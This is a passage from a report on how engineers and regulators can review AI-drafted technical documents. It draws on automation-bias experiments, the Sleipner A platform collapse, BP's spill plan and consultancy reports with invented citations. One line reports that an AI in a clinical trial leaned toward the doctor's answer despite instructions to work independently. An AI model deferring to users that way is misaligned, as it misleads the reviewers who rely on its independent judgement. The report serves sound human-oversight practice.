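Progress on wrong numbers has been less steady. The guessing rate fell by almost half from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, but rose again with the later GPT-6.2 Astra. The test may have changed between those last two models, which would make their results less comparable.

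Omissions appear to be the hardest errors to reduce. In the Idaho comparison, ChatGPT's score for factual correctness rose from 2 to 5 with the newer model, but its score for completeness stayed at 3. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of questions about software code because it was more likely to omit key facts, even though its score on the firm's general index rose by two points.

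GDP.pdf, a test on professional documents, gives a similar result. Surge AI built it from 100 files with 4,592 pages of text, tables, charts and footnotes, and experts wrote 1,275 criteria for the answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the best model in September, GPT-6 Astra, met every criterion on 33.2% of the tasks. If each file has one task, a task has about 13 criteria, and a model that meets each of them 92% of the time would meet all 13 on about a third of tasks. Its typical answer would have only one or two points missing or wrong.

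Claude scored five throughout the Idaho comparison, which is evidence against the idea that omissions always come last. A model that can see all the documents and has a good outline may leave out very little. The evidence supports an expectation about the order, but a firm would have to test its own tool to know whether that order holds.

If the order holds, it changes what a review finds. Suppose a reviewer notices every surface error, half of the statements about the wrong design, one in five wrong numbers, and no omissions. The counts below are invented to show the effect.

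| Kind of error | In an older model's draft | Found | In a newer model's draft | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface errors | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong design | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong numbers | 10 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Missing items | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 55 | 37 | 11 | 2 |

The newer draft is better, and the number of errors that escape review falls from 18 to 9. But the same reviewer, working just as hard, catches only 18% of the errors instead of 67%. The 30 visible faults in the older draft would also make most people suspicious of the rest of the document. In the newer draft, the reviewer finds two mistakes in a clean-looking chapter and may reasonably conclude that little else is wrong.

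A firm that switches to a better model therefore can't assume that its reviewers will still find the same share of errors, even if they use the same method and spend the same amount of time.

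## Reading an AI draft without deferring to it

A reviewer who reads an AI draft from start to finish sees its answer before working one out. Pilots and control-room staff had the same problem long before language models. Psychologists call the result *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself.

Sometimes the reviewer accepts a wrong output. Suppose the draft for the beam connection uses the higher bolt resistance of 121 kN, and the reviewer ticks it without checking the bolt lengths on the drawing. The reviewer may also assume there is no problem because the draft doesn't mention one. For example, the draft raises no concern about twist, so the reviewer does not check for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks, notes that older automation has led people to make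 both mistakes in aviation and monitoring work. It also cites evidence of automation bias in medical diagnosis with AI.

People can misjudge how they will behave. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, describes pilots who said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automatic alert, but did so in the simulator. Surveys in which people report their own careful habits therefore deserve some caution. According to Allwork.Space, nearly nine in ten US engineers say they check AI's maths by hand, and most of the software engineers surveyed for *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026) rejected the idea of deploying AI-written code without review.

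### How a run of good drafts teaches carelessness

People soon stop using a tool that often fails. Stein is more worried about one that is right 95% of the time, because by the time it makes a serious error, its users have learned from experience that checking is usually a waste of effort.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that built up trust in this way. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

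| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment cannot show how much those ten added to the effect. Also, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, a much higher error rate than a firm would tolerate in a drafting tool.

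Noticing an obvious mistake can make reviewers pay attention again. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people said they checked AI output less when the stakes seemed low, time was short, the task bored them or they were confident in the tool. One of them found that an AI had cited an article that did not exist, and said this "snapped me out of it". If newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, as the Idaho comparison suggests, reviewers will get fewer of these reminders.

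### Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts

The closest experiment to reviewing an AI-written document comes from primary care. Biro and colleagues published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, and both Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* and PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarise it. Twenty practising doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. They had to edit the replies as needed and "send" them. Four of the drafts contained significant errors, and each of these errors has a counterpart in engineering.

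| Error in the draft reply | Doctors who missed it | A similar error in an engineering document |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelt name of a medicine | At least 13 of 20 | Wrong part number or bolt grade |
| Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination | At least 13 of 20 | A superseded edition of a design code |
| No mention of urgent signs of a possible blood clot | At least 13 of 20 | A warning in the site data that the analysis ignores |
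| A child's diabetic emergency treated as a stomach bug | 15 of 20 | Sound advice about the wrong design |

On average the doctors missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts. Only one of the 20 doctors corrected all four, and the rest each sent at least one reply with an error in it.

Seven to nine of the 20 doctors sent each faulty draft without editing it. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four doctors per draft made edits but left the error in. Edits are therefore weak evidence that a reviewer examined the substance.

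Afterwards, 95% of the doctors called the drafts helpful, 90% said they trusted them, 80% said the drafts had reduced their mental workload, and 70% were satisfied with the drafts' accuracy. Fifteen doctors (75%) considered the drafts safe to use, although at least 14 of them had just sent a faulty one.

Those ratings are less strange than they look, because a reviewer's opinion of a tool rests on the errors the reviewer noticed. Suppose one section in 20 of a tool's drafts contains a serious error. A reviewer who finds every error has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of reading 20 sections without meeting one. A reviewer who finds only a third of them, as these doctors did, has a chance of

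(1 − 0.05 ÷ 3)²⁰ ≈ 0.71,

or 71%. The less a reviewer finds, the better the tool seems, and the weaker the reason to look harder next time.

### What carries over to engineering

The doctors resemble engineering reviewers in that they were qualified, the questions were ordinary ones in their field, and most of the drafts were fine. The reply about the child was probably a good answer to a parent whose child has a stomach virus, just as the Idaho tool's passage on boric acid would have suited a water-cooled reactor. The doctors had the signs of the emergency in front of them in the parent's message, but an engineering reviewer may have to open another file to find out that something is wrong.

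Other differences favour the engineer. The doctors were clearing an inbox and had not been assigned to look for errors, as a checker is. A checker can also redo a calculation, and a second person often looks at it before anyone builds. The experiment was small, and because every doctor worked from AI drafts, it cannot show how many would have missed the same emergency when writing the reply themselves. The two-thirds figure is a reason for concern about engineering reviews, but it is not an estimate of how often they catch errors.

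No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested practising engineers on AI-written documents. The closest is *Adopting "blackbox" engineering advice* (Nandy, Herrera and Goucher-Lambert, 2025), in which 90 people, mostly engineering students with only five working professionals, chose the better of two jet-engine brackets 30 times. A simulated AI recommended one bracket each time. When one bracket was actually better, the recommendation was right 71% of the time.

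These participants deferred too little. The typical participant followed the recommendation in 57% of those pairs in the first experiment and 62% in the second. They chose the better bracket about 76% of the time, slightly more often than the simulated AI did. When the two brackets were equally good, so that the recommendation was arbitrary, participants in the first experiment followed it 78% of the time. In the second, where they had to consider manufacturing time as well as weight and stiffness, they followed it no more often than chance.

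One explanation is that the students could see each bracket's weight and deflection on a graph beside the recommendation, so a bad recommendation conflicted with evidence already on the screen. In an AI-written report, the number in the text may be the only one reviewers see unless they look for another. The students also knew from practice rounds that the advice was sometimes wrong, and they had not seen a long run of good drafts.

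Two other studies show why AI-written engineering drafts could be hard to judge, although neither tested reviewers. Topcu and Husain (2025), in *Trust at Your Own Peril*, had language models write parts of a systems engineering document and compared them with an expert's version. The two looked very similar, but the AI text had serious faults that a reader could easily miss. *Prudent AI Integration in Technical Decision-Making* (2026) follows one designer who took AI advice on the wiring for a home heat pump. The advice was plausible but left out key requirements of the US electrical code. The designer discovered the omissions by questioning the assumptions behind the advice.

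### Stein's argument about nuclear safety reviews

Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a research organisation in Washington, writes about regulators who use AI to summarise a safety submission or flag problems in it, but reviewers face much the same pressures when AI wrote the submission. He argues that "When the AI makes an error, will anyone catch it?" is a more important question than the usual one of how often the AI makes an error. The answer depends on the reviewers' skills, who is responsible, and whether reviewers still form their own judgements. A more accurate tool does not settle any of these matters, and may make them worse.

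Most research on automation bias concerns decisions that take seconds or minutes. A nuclear review can take months, and Stein thinks the slow pace protects the review in some ways. Reviewers have time to think, later layers of staff can catch what earlier ones missed, and the rules require written reasons that others can challenge. But written reasons only help if the reviewer worked them out, and a reader can't tell from the file whether the reviewer did that or repeated the AI's reasoning.

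The slow pace also creates risks. Over months of reliable output, reviewers come to assume that nothing is wrong when the tool flags nothing. The documents are so long and dense that reviewers are tempted to let the software do the reading. Staff who no longer do routine analysis gradually lose the skill to notice a bad analysis, and each may assume that someone else has checked.

Stein's evidence that extra time helps comes from experiments on risky choices, which are quite different from document review. It is also unclear whether time pressure makes people defer to machines. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among pathologists, notes that some earlier experiments found more reliance on automation under time pressure and others found less. A client therefore can't count on a generous schedule to prevent deference.

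Stein proposes five controls. Reviewers should form their own view of safety-significant findings before they see the AI's. The tool should display its uncertainty and limits prominently. Each finding should link to the evidence behind it. Staff should periodically do reviews without AI. A named person should be responsible for each judgement.

### How the controls fare in experiments

**Forming a view first.** Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, explains why it should matter whether an engineer looks for hazards before or after reading an AI's list. An engineer who starts from the list tends to think in its categories. Checking the entries is a finite task with visible progress, so it crowds out the open-ended search for hazards the list omits. Siddique estimates, but did not measure, that checking takes 60 to 70% of the effort. An engineer who looks for hazards before reading the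 list avoids both effects, but may still doubt a hazard that the AI did not list. The paper is theoretical, and the experiments give it only partial support.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 doctors to see an AI's diagnosis either before or after giving their own. Doctors who saw it first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be chance. Doctors using ordinary reference works and no AI scored 75%. Answering first took 9% longer per case (688 seconds instead of 631), or 15% longer (723 seconds) without the six participants who did not follow the instructions. The AI alone scored higher than the doctors, so deferring to it usually helped. The trial does not show which order is better when the AI is wrong.

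Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, come closer to that question. They had 46 doctors answer a total of 736 skin-disease questions, then showed them the AI's answer with its sources and let them change their answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the doctor kept the right answer in 31 of them. Writing an answer first therefore gave at most some protection, and the study had no comparison group that saw the AI's answer first.

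*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises earlier work on similar measures, known as *cognitive forcing*, which make people commit to a judgement or wait before they see a recommendation. In simple one-off decisions, these measures reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But in an experiment where 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, three such measures failed, especially among participants who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

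So the experiments do not show that writing an answer first prevents deference. It is still worth doing in an engineering review, because it takes little effort and leaves a record. If the reviewer's note gives 100 kN per bolt and the draft gives 75, someone has to explain the difference.

**Slowing the reviewer down.** *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants whose trust in the AI was above 8 out of 10 had to wait ten seconds after seeing its recommendation before deciding. They relied on it less when it was wrong, and their decisions improved. When trust was low, a ten-second "AI is thinking" message before the recommendation had no such benefit. The pause probably works by giving people time to consider an answer they can already see.

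How reviewers use the time also matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people AI plans and drafts for writing tasks. One group first had to answer questions about the plan's assumptions, another had to say how changing a step would change the result, and a third did both. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most and added no mental load. Doing both was no better. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, which is another reason not to choose a review method by how useful it feels.

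General warnings about an AI's limits do little to prevent deference. Stein cites a systematic review that found automation bias even among people who had been told the system was imperfect. He also describes a trial in which a deliberately biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points from their unaided level. With explanations added, the drop was 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could be chance. Training does not guarantee that people will catch an AI's errors either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received advice with planted errors scored significantly lower than those who received sound advice. Because all the doctors had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether it helped.

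A warning about a specific limit, such as "This tool could not read the tables in the design report," is probably more useful than "This tool may make mistakes," which applies to every page. The specific warning shows the reviewer where values are likely to be missing or invented.

**Links to evidence.** Chanda and colleagues asked the doctors to judge whether the AI's sources supported its answer. When the doctor was right and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 where one did. The doctors were not assigned to see good or bad sources, and some may have judged a source as supportive because the AI's answer had already persuaded them. Even so, a link does not protect a reviewer who checks only whether the source seems to agree. Links were valuable when the AI was right, and doctors who had been wrong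 adopted its answer in 93 of 121 cases with apparent support and 17 of 50 without.

**Working without AI.** Stein supports this control by analogy with aviation, where training that exposes pilots to deliberate automation failures reduces automation bias more than warnings do, but doesn't eliminate it. A design office could do the equivalent by occasionally checking a connection or load calculation from the drawings alone. This maintains reviewers' skills and gives the firm a result to compare with its AI-assisted reviews.

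**Accountability.** Stein cites experiments in which people who felt personally accountable made fewer mistakes of both kinds, while having to follow a procedure did not protect them in the same way. He also suggests tracking how often reviewers accept or change AI output. A firm should not rely on that count alone, because the doctors who edited faulty replies still left the errors in.

### A reading procedure

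Stein would reserve the independent first judgement for findings where an undetected error could do serious harm, and the full procedure below makes sense in the same cases. The first step takes minutes for a single bolted connection.

1. Before opening the draft, read the drawings, the loads and the requirements. Write down the main results you expect, with a rough range, and the subjects the document has to cover. For the beam connection, the note might read: "300 kN, 50 mm off the column face. Twist adds to the shear. Expect about 100 kN on the outer bolts, so four bolts may not be enough."
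2. Save the note with the date. If you later ask an AI tool for an independent answer, keep the note out of the request. Transcripts from Everett and colleagues' trial suggest that their AI leaned towards the doctor's answer even though its instructions told it to work independently.
3. Find out which tool and model wrote the draft, which files it had, and which of them it could not read. Mark the parts of the document that depend on those files.
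4. Go to the results first and compare them with your note, before reading the reasoning that leads to them.
5. Settle each difference from the drawings, the design code or your own calculation. The draft's explanation is not enough, and neither is a source that seems to agree until you have confirmed that it applies to this project. Change your own figure only when you have found the mistake in it.
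6. Where the results agree, list the assumptions that the draft relies on and check the ones that would change the answer if they were false.
7. Treat every subject on your list that the draft does not mention as an open question, until someone supplies it or records why the document does not need it.
8. Before approving, stop and write down what you examined and what you compared it with. Corrections to wording do not belong on that list.

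A reviewer who has already read the draft cannot do the first step properly. A colleague who has not seen the draft should instead write the expected results from the drawings and loads, and the reviewer can then continue from step 4.

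## Checking the calculations

Under the reading procedure, reviewers work out their own expected result before they open the draft. The loss of the Sleipner A platform in 1991 shows that even a rough hand calculation can expose an error that the users of a large computer model and several layers of formal review had missed.

### How Sleipner A sank

Sleipner A was to produce gas in the North Sea for Statoil, Norway's state oil company. Its deck would stand on a hollow concrete base 110 metres high, which Norwegian Contractors built in a fjord near Stavanger. The base was a cluster of 24 tall cells, four of which continued upwards as shafts. On 23 August 1991 a crew was lowering the base almost completely under water so that the deck could be floated over it. Lowering it this far puts more water pressure on the walls than they are ever under at sea.

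The crew heard a loud bang, and water poured into one shaft at almost 1,000 tonnes a minute, according to Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018). All 22 people on board escaped. The base sank after about 18 minutes and imploded on the way down. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) puts the cost of the base at $180 million and the total loss at about $700 million. The design firm had hired Collins and Vecchio, engineers at the University of Toronto, to study the failure.

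Where the cells met, their walls enclosed 32 small triangular spaces called tricells. These were open at the top and filled with water as the base went down, so the water pushed on walls that had much less pressure on the other side. One of these walls failed at the pressure of about 65 metres of water. It should have carried 70 metres safely and, with a safety factor of 1.5, should not have failed before 105 metres.

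One cause was the computer analysis, which greatly underestimated the shear in the wall. Shear is the force that tends to slide one part of a wall past the next, and here it was greatest at the wall's ends. Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991) reports that investigators found the computed forces were only 53% of the correct values, which confirms the usual figure of a 47% underestimate. Wackers's *Resonating Cultures* (2004) puts the underestimate at about 43%, and *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), from the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, puts it at about 45%.

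The other cause was the layout of the steel inside the wall. Stirrups, the bars that tie the two faces of a wall together and resist shear, stopped just below where the wall failed. Bars with a steel plate on each end crossed the corner of the tricell, but they were only about a metre long. Collins and colleagues calculated that the wall could have carried about 20 metres more water if the stirrups had continued higher, or if those bars had been half a metre longer. Either change would probably have saved the base that day, though without the full safety margin.

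### Why the reviews passed it

The designers used finite element analysis, in which a program divides a structure into small blocks, or elements, calculates how their corners move and works out the forces from that. Small, regular elements generally give better results. The Sleipner model had 23,000 elements for the whole base, so only a few fitted across each tricell wall. According to Wackers, who interviewed the engineers, a late change to the shape of the tricell corners cut that number from six to four, and the team thought this would not affect accuracy.

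Veritec, the outside verifier, questioned the irregular shape of some elements. Two consultants then reviewed them, and the team corrected some but left those in the tricells, which were skewed by 13 and 26 degrees. It left them because, according to its handbook, elements skewed by up to 45 degrees would give good results, and because similar elements had passed review on an earlier platform.

Veritec saw only the documents that Statoil selected for it. Statoil had also cut its own staff's design review hours and relied more on the contractor's quality procedures.

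The engineers checked some places by hand, but Collins and colleagues explain that the software chose which places. It compared force with strength at several thousand locations for several hundred load cases and listed the critical locations. It never listed the tricell walls because it underestimated the shear at their ends and overestimated their strength.

Wackers argues that the designers made no error, because they broke no fixed rule, their choices passed every review, and the fault was visible only to people who already knew where the wall had cracked. This is a fair defence of the decision about the elements, but a weaker defence of the missing hand calculation, which could be done without any judgement about elements. The designers also had reason to look at the tricells, because an earlier platform had cracked at the tricell corners in the 1970s.

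The same error was in the base of Draugen, which Norwegian Contractors was building for Shell. Shell stopped work on it for about three months while its own staff and outside experts repeated the analysis.

### The check that would have found it

NAFEMS shows the check on a simplified tricell, with a wall that spans 5 metres between its corners and is 0.55 metres thick. Take a strip of this wall one metre high, with water pressing evenly on it at a pressure *p*. The total force on the strip is 5*p*. Only the two ends hold the strip in place, and because the wall is symmetrical each end carries half:

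shear at each end = 5*p* ÷ 2 = 2.5*p*.

At a depth of 70 metres the pressure is about 700 kN per square metre, so the shear is about 1,750 kN at each end. If a model gives only 53% of this, or about 930 kN, the two ends would carry 1,860 kN of a 3,500 kN load, leaving 1,640 kN unsupported. A reviewer can see from this that something is wrong without knowing anything about finite elements.

The shear result is exact because it follows from the balance of forces alone. Other quantities also depend on how much the corners give. NAFEMS's hand calculation put the bending moment at the end of the wall at 2.08*p*, and a detailed computer model gave about one eighth less. The hand figure for compression along the wall was roughly 10% too low. A reviewer who knows the limits of the rough method can accept differences of that size, but not a shear force that is 47% too low.

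NAFEMS also reconstructed how the computer analysis went wrong. The shear rises steadily from zero at the middle of the wall to its maximum at the ends, but the program reports the stress at the centre of each element, some way in from the end. With distorted elements like those in the Sleipner model, the reported shear was off by 48% at that point and by 62% as an estimate of the shear at the end of the wall. The forces at the corners of the elements still balanced the water load exactly, so in this reconstruction anyone could have found the correct shear by adding them up.

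The hand check reveals the wrong force, but it doesn't show whether the wall is strong enough. Collins and colleagues found that the Norwegian design code of 1977 predicted failure at a head of 120 metres, almost twice the head at which the wall actually failed and above the required 105. A checker who had the right shear and trusted the code's strength formula might still have passed the wall. Statoil's investigators also concluded that correct forces would not have been enough, because the joint needed its own analysis. But finding that the shear force was wrong by almost half would have been a good reason to stop and examine everything else about that wall.

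The engineers designed the replacement with the hand methods they had used on the first such platforms 20 years earlier. They had designed the whole base, and the builders had finished most of it, by the time new computer results arrived.

### How many errors checkers find

Sleipner is a single case, famous because the checking failed. Measurements of ordinary design checking are rare, and the classic ones come from Australian studies in the 1980s. *Checking Models in Structural Design* (Stewart and Melchers, 1989) covered self-checking, in which people review their own work; detailed checking, in which someone else goes through the calculation; and overview checks.

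To test detailed checking, Stewart and Melchers gave practising structural engineers a set of calculations for the wind load on a low-rise frame, with several errors planted in it. They compared detection of each error with its size, its effect on the finished design and the time the engineer spent. Earlier formulas for these relationships were too simple, so they proposed new ones that account for the size of the error, the time spent and the checker's experience.

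An error's effect on a design depends on the design's spare strength as well as the error's size. Leaving the twist out of the beam connection makes the calculated force on the outer bolts 24% too low, so four bolts seem enough when the connection needs five. The same 24% would change nothing in a connection with twice the strength it needs. At Sleipner, the underestimate was one reason the wall had no stirrups where it failed.

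The same research programme simulated the design of a rafter, or sloping roof beam, in a steel-framed building. Two separate checks were often enough to virtually eliminate failures from human error, and checks that found 60% to 90% of errors improved reliability most. *Optimization of Structural Design Checking* (1989) added the cost of checking to a model of the same kind of rafter. The best strategy was a thorough self-check and an overview check, plus one independent check if a failure would be catastrophic.

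Stewart and Melchers called their data limited and their results preliminary. The self-checking data came from engineering undergraduates' exam answers. The data for the other two checks came from surveys of practising engineers, who may have checked more carefully than they would on a busy day. The results are also for a steel rafter, which is a routine design with a well-known method. Two checks are worth much less where both can miss the same error, as the arithmetic of shared blind spots showed.

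A later simulation helps explain how a modest check can prevent most failures. De Haan, Terwel and Al-Jibouri (2014), in *Design of a Human Reliability Assessment model for structural engineering*, modelled the design of a concrete beam in an office building. Without any check, 78% of the designs were free of errors. Self-checking raised this to 85%, and a superior's check to 89%. The superior in the model only checked whether the result looked realistic and sent doubtful designs back.

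The superior's check cut the calculated chance of failure by more than those four extra points might suggest. With an experienced designer, the chance fell from 1.1 to 0.3 per thousand for a beam in a frame, and from 5.2 to 1.0 per thousand for a single beam. The check removed nearly all the errors that left the beam with far too little steel, but missed many less harmful ones. De Haan and colleagues warn that the underlying error rates are subjective, so the figures are useful only for comparing one way of working with another.

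### Following the steps or starting again

A detailed checker can follow the author's calculation line by line, or calculate the result by another method without looking at the author's work. The table shows which errors each approach is likely to find. It is based on reasoning from cases like Sleipner, because nobody appears to have tested both approaches on the same documents.

| Error | Following the author's steps | Recomputing by another method |
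|---|---|---|
| Slip in arithmetic or units | Finds it, and shows the line | Finds it if the result changes noticeably |
| Two slips that cancel out | Finds both | Misses them |
| Wrong input | Finds it only by going back to the source | Finds it only if the checker takes the input from the source separately |
| Missing effect, such as the twist on the bolts | Usually misses it | Usually finds it |
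| Fault in a computer model | Misses it, because the steps are inside the program | Finds it if it is large enough |
| Wrong formula in the design code | Misses it | Misses it, unless the other method avoids the code |

The Toronto engineers avoided the code's formula by using a program based on their own laboratory tests of reinforced concrete. Its first run on the tricell predicted failure at 62 metres.

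Recomputing can show that two results differ, but not which one is wrong. The reviewer then has to follow the steps of both calculations to find where they first differ, so it works best to recompute first and compare the steps afterward.

The easiest form of recomputation is a *plausibility check*, a comparison with a rough estimate or with how the structure ought to behave. Werkle and Bock (1996), in *Zur Anwendung der Finite-Element-Methode in der Praxis* ("On the use of the finite element method in practice"), collected errors that German checking engineers had found in real projects. In one, the designer of a foundation had entered the stiffness of the ground as 10,000 instead of 10. A plausibility check would have caught the error, but the designer had not made one. In another, the designer had treated the walls standing on a ground slab as rigid supports, as if the slab were a ceiling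 resting on them. As a result, the program calculated bending in the wrong direction, both under the walls and between them.

Werkle and Bock observed that the more complex a program is, the more its users tend to believe its results, because they can no longer easily check them. An overview check can find an input that is 1,000 times too large, but finding errors as small as those in the Idaho laboratory's containment pressures takes a proper calculation or a look at the source.

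How a checker explores a model also affects what they notice. Savoie and Frey (2012), in *Detecting mistakes in engineering models*, asked 54 engineers to improve a design using a model that contained a planted mistake they had not been told about. Half changed one input at a time, and the other half followed a statistical plan that changes several inputs at once, an efficient way to explore a design. Afterwards, 14 of the 27 who changed one input at a time identified the mistake, compared with one of the other 27. Knowing the subject also helped, but less than the method did.

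A likely explanation is that an engineer can predict what one change should do, and is surprised when the result is different. When several inputs change together, almost any result seems possible. The participants were designing rather than reviewing, and nearly half of the better group still missed the mistake. But changing one input at a time takes a reviewer almost no effort if they have a version of the calculation they can run.

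### What changes when AI writes the calculation

An AI system can write a short, clear calculation for the beam connection that leaves out the twist. Each line follows from the one before, so a reviewer is led to confirm them one by one and reaches the same wrong conclusion. The lines may not even show how the system got its answer, because a language model can write a plausible derivation for a figure it took from an old report.

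Recomputing takes much less time than it used to. A reviewer who knows which method to use can have an AI tool write a short program for the bolt forces within minutes. At Sleipner, a program could have compared the shear at the ends of every straight tricell wall with half the water load on that wall, for every load case, so the check would not have depended on the software's list of critical places.

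The reviewer should still choose the method. A tool asked only to "check this connection" could omit the twist again, so the reviewer should ask for the force on each bolt, including the effect of the 50 mm between the bolts and the column. Whether an AI system can be trusted to choose the checks itself would have to be established by testing such systems.

A firm can also require AI drafts to arrive in a form that makes recomputation easy. This asks little of the software, which can produce a table or a program as readily as a paragraph. Each calculation should come with:

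- A table of the inputs, giving the value, the unit, the source and the usual range of each. The range matters because the wrong ground stiffness in Werkle and Bock's example had the right unit.
- Units within the calculation itself, so that the software refuses to add a force to a bending moment.
- A file that the reviewer can run and that produces every figure in the document, with the name and version of each program. Werkle and Bock describe an update to a reputable beam program that broke a load case the old version had calculated correctly.
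- A plain description of the method, including how each part is supported and which effects the calculation leaves out.
- The total load and the total of the supporting forces for each load case, for the whole structure and for the main parts. At Sleipner the totals for one wall would have been enough.
- Results for all locations, so that the reviewer can look at places the program did not mark as critical.

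Rerunning the supplied file shows only that the document reports its output correctly. The reviewer should therefore recompute the main results from the drawings before running the file, then change its inputs one at a time, predicting each effect beforehand. For the beam connection, moving the bolts from 50 mm to 100 mm away from the column should double the sideways force on the outer bolts, from 64 to about 129 kN, and raise the total force on each from 99 to about 149 kN. If the file still gives 75 kN, the calculation does not include the twist.

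## Tracing statements to their sources

A reviewer can recompute the force on a bolt, but has to check the load on the beam and the grade of the steel against other documents. *Traceability* means that a reader can follow each statement back to its source. Reviewers often skipped these checks before AI existed, as they did with an oil company's plan for cleaning up spills.

### The walruses in BP's plan

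On 20 April 2010 the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people. More than four million barrels of oil escaped from the well, which belonged to BP. In 2009 the Minerals Management Service (MMS), then the US regulator of offshore drilling, had approved BP's 582-page response plan for spills in the Gulf.

The Associated Press examined the plan after the explosion, and the Christian Science Monitor published its findings in *BP's gulf oil spill response plan lists the walrus*. The plan listed walruses, sea otters, sea lions and seals among the sensitive wildlife, none of which live near the Gulf. It named Peter Lutz, a sea turtle specialist, as an expert to contact at the University of Miami, but he had left Miami almost 20 years earlier and had died in 2005. Several other experts' phone numbers were wrong, and the web address for a clean-up contractor led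 to a defunct page in Japanese.

Congressional staff then compared BP's plan with plans from Chevron, ConocoPhillips, ExxonMobil and Shell. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Drilling Down on America's Energy Future* (2010), the transcript of a hearing on 15 June, records that one contractor wrote all five plans and that about 90% of their content was identical. Four of the five discussed walruses, and three gave a phone number for the same dead expert. The walrus passages probably came from a plan for Alaska or another cold coast, though the hearing did not establish that.

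The walruses did no harm, but the plan's claims about BP's ability to respond to a spill had the same weakness and mattered much more. The plan stated that BP could handle a spill of 250,000 barrels a day, several times the rate at which the well was leaking. In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling concluded that the response capacity in the industry's plans did not exist. A reader who knows some biology can see that walruses don't belong in the Gulf, but to check the 250,000-barrel figure, the reader would have had to trace it to contracts, boats and equipment.

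*Did Anyone Actually Read BP's Oil Spill Response Plan?*, a press release from the American watchdog group PEER, argued that the errors suggested no regulator had seriously read the plan. That is probably true of the wildlife pages. But MMS rules required a plan to include a worst-case spill, the path the oil would take and a response strategy. A reviewer who confirmed that each item was present could have approved the plan in good faith without asking whether the contents were true.

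The people most likely to notice the walruses rarely saw the plans. According to the commission, MMS did not send the plans to other federal agencies for comment, and its own environmental staff examined only a few in detail. The public could not read them even after approval. The commission proposed that the Coast Guard, the Environmental Protection Agency and the national ocean agency also have to approve each plan, and that the regulator verify that companies can do what they promise in their plans.

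Comparing BP's plan with ExxonMobil's would have been little help, because the same author wrote both and used nearly the same sentence in each, even on what to do about an uncontrolled well.

### Invented references in consultancy reports

A copied passage has a real source that belongs somewhere else, but a language model can also invent a source. In May 2025 the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador published a 526-page report on its shortage of nurses and doctors, for which it had paid the consultancy Deloitte nearly $1.6 million. Six months later the Independent, a local news outlet, found that the report cited papers that did not exist (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*).

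The checks that exposed the references needed little knowledge of health policy. One cited paper did not appear in the database of the journal that had supposedly published it. The report named Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing researcher, as an author of another paper. She told the Independent that the paper does not exist and that she had worked with only three of her six supposed co-authors.

Deloitte replied that it stood by its recommendations, that it had used AI only to support a small number of citations, and that correcting them did not affect the findings. The recommendations as a whole may be unaffected, but according to the Independent, the report drew conclusions about cost-effectiveness from made-up papers, and those conclusions have lost their evidence. Replacing an invented paper with a real one would only show that someone can find a source that agrees.

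Deloitte had already had to partially refund the Australian government for a report on the country's welfare system after a researcher noticed references to non-existent papers and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Similar cases followed in 2026. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of*, covered one at KPMG and a warning from GPTZero, which sells AI-text detection software, that invented citations are becoming more common. TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* reported fabricated citations and footnotes in several PwC reports. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Fake citations, nonexistent studies*, collected five cases in which AI-made text or citations got into government documents.

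Outsiders found the errors in both Deloitte reports, as they did in BP's plan, after the client or regulator had accepted the document. Two governments therefore published reports whose references they had not looked up. Other clients may catch such errors before publication, but those cases seldom reach the news.

None of these is an engineering document. A brief news search found no case of invented references in an engineering report, infrastructure study or environmental assessment. This is weak evidence that none exist, because calculations and safety analyses usually go to only a few organisations, and outsiders cannot look up the drawing numbers and test certificates these documents cite. The closest evidence is from the Idaho trial, where the AI tool gave a leak rate that was not in any source.

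### How to trace a statement

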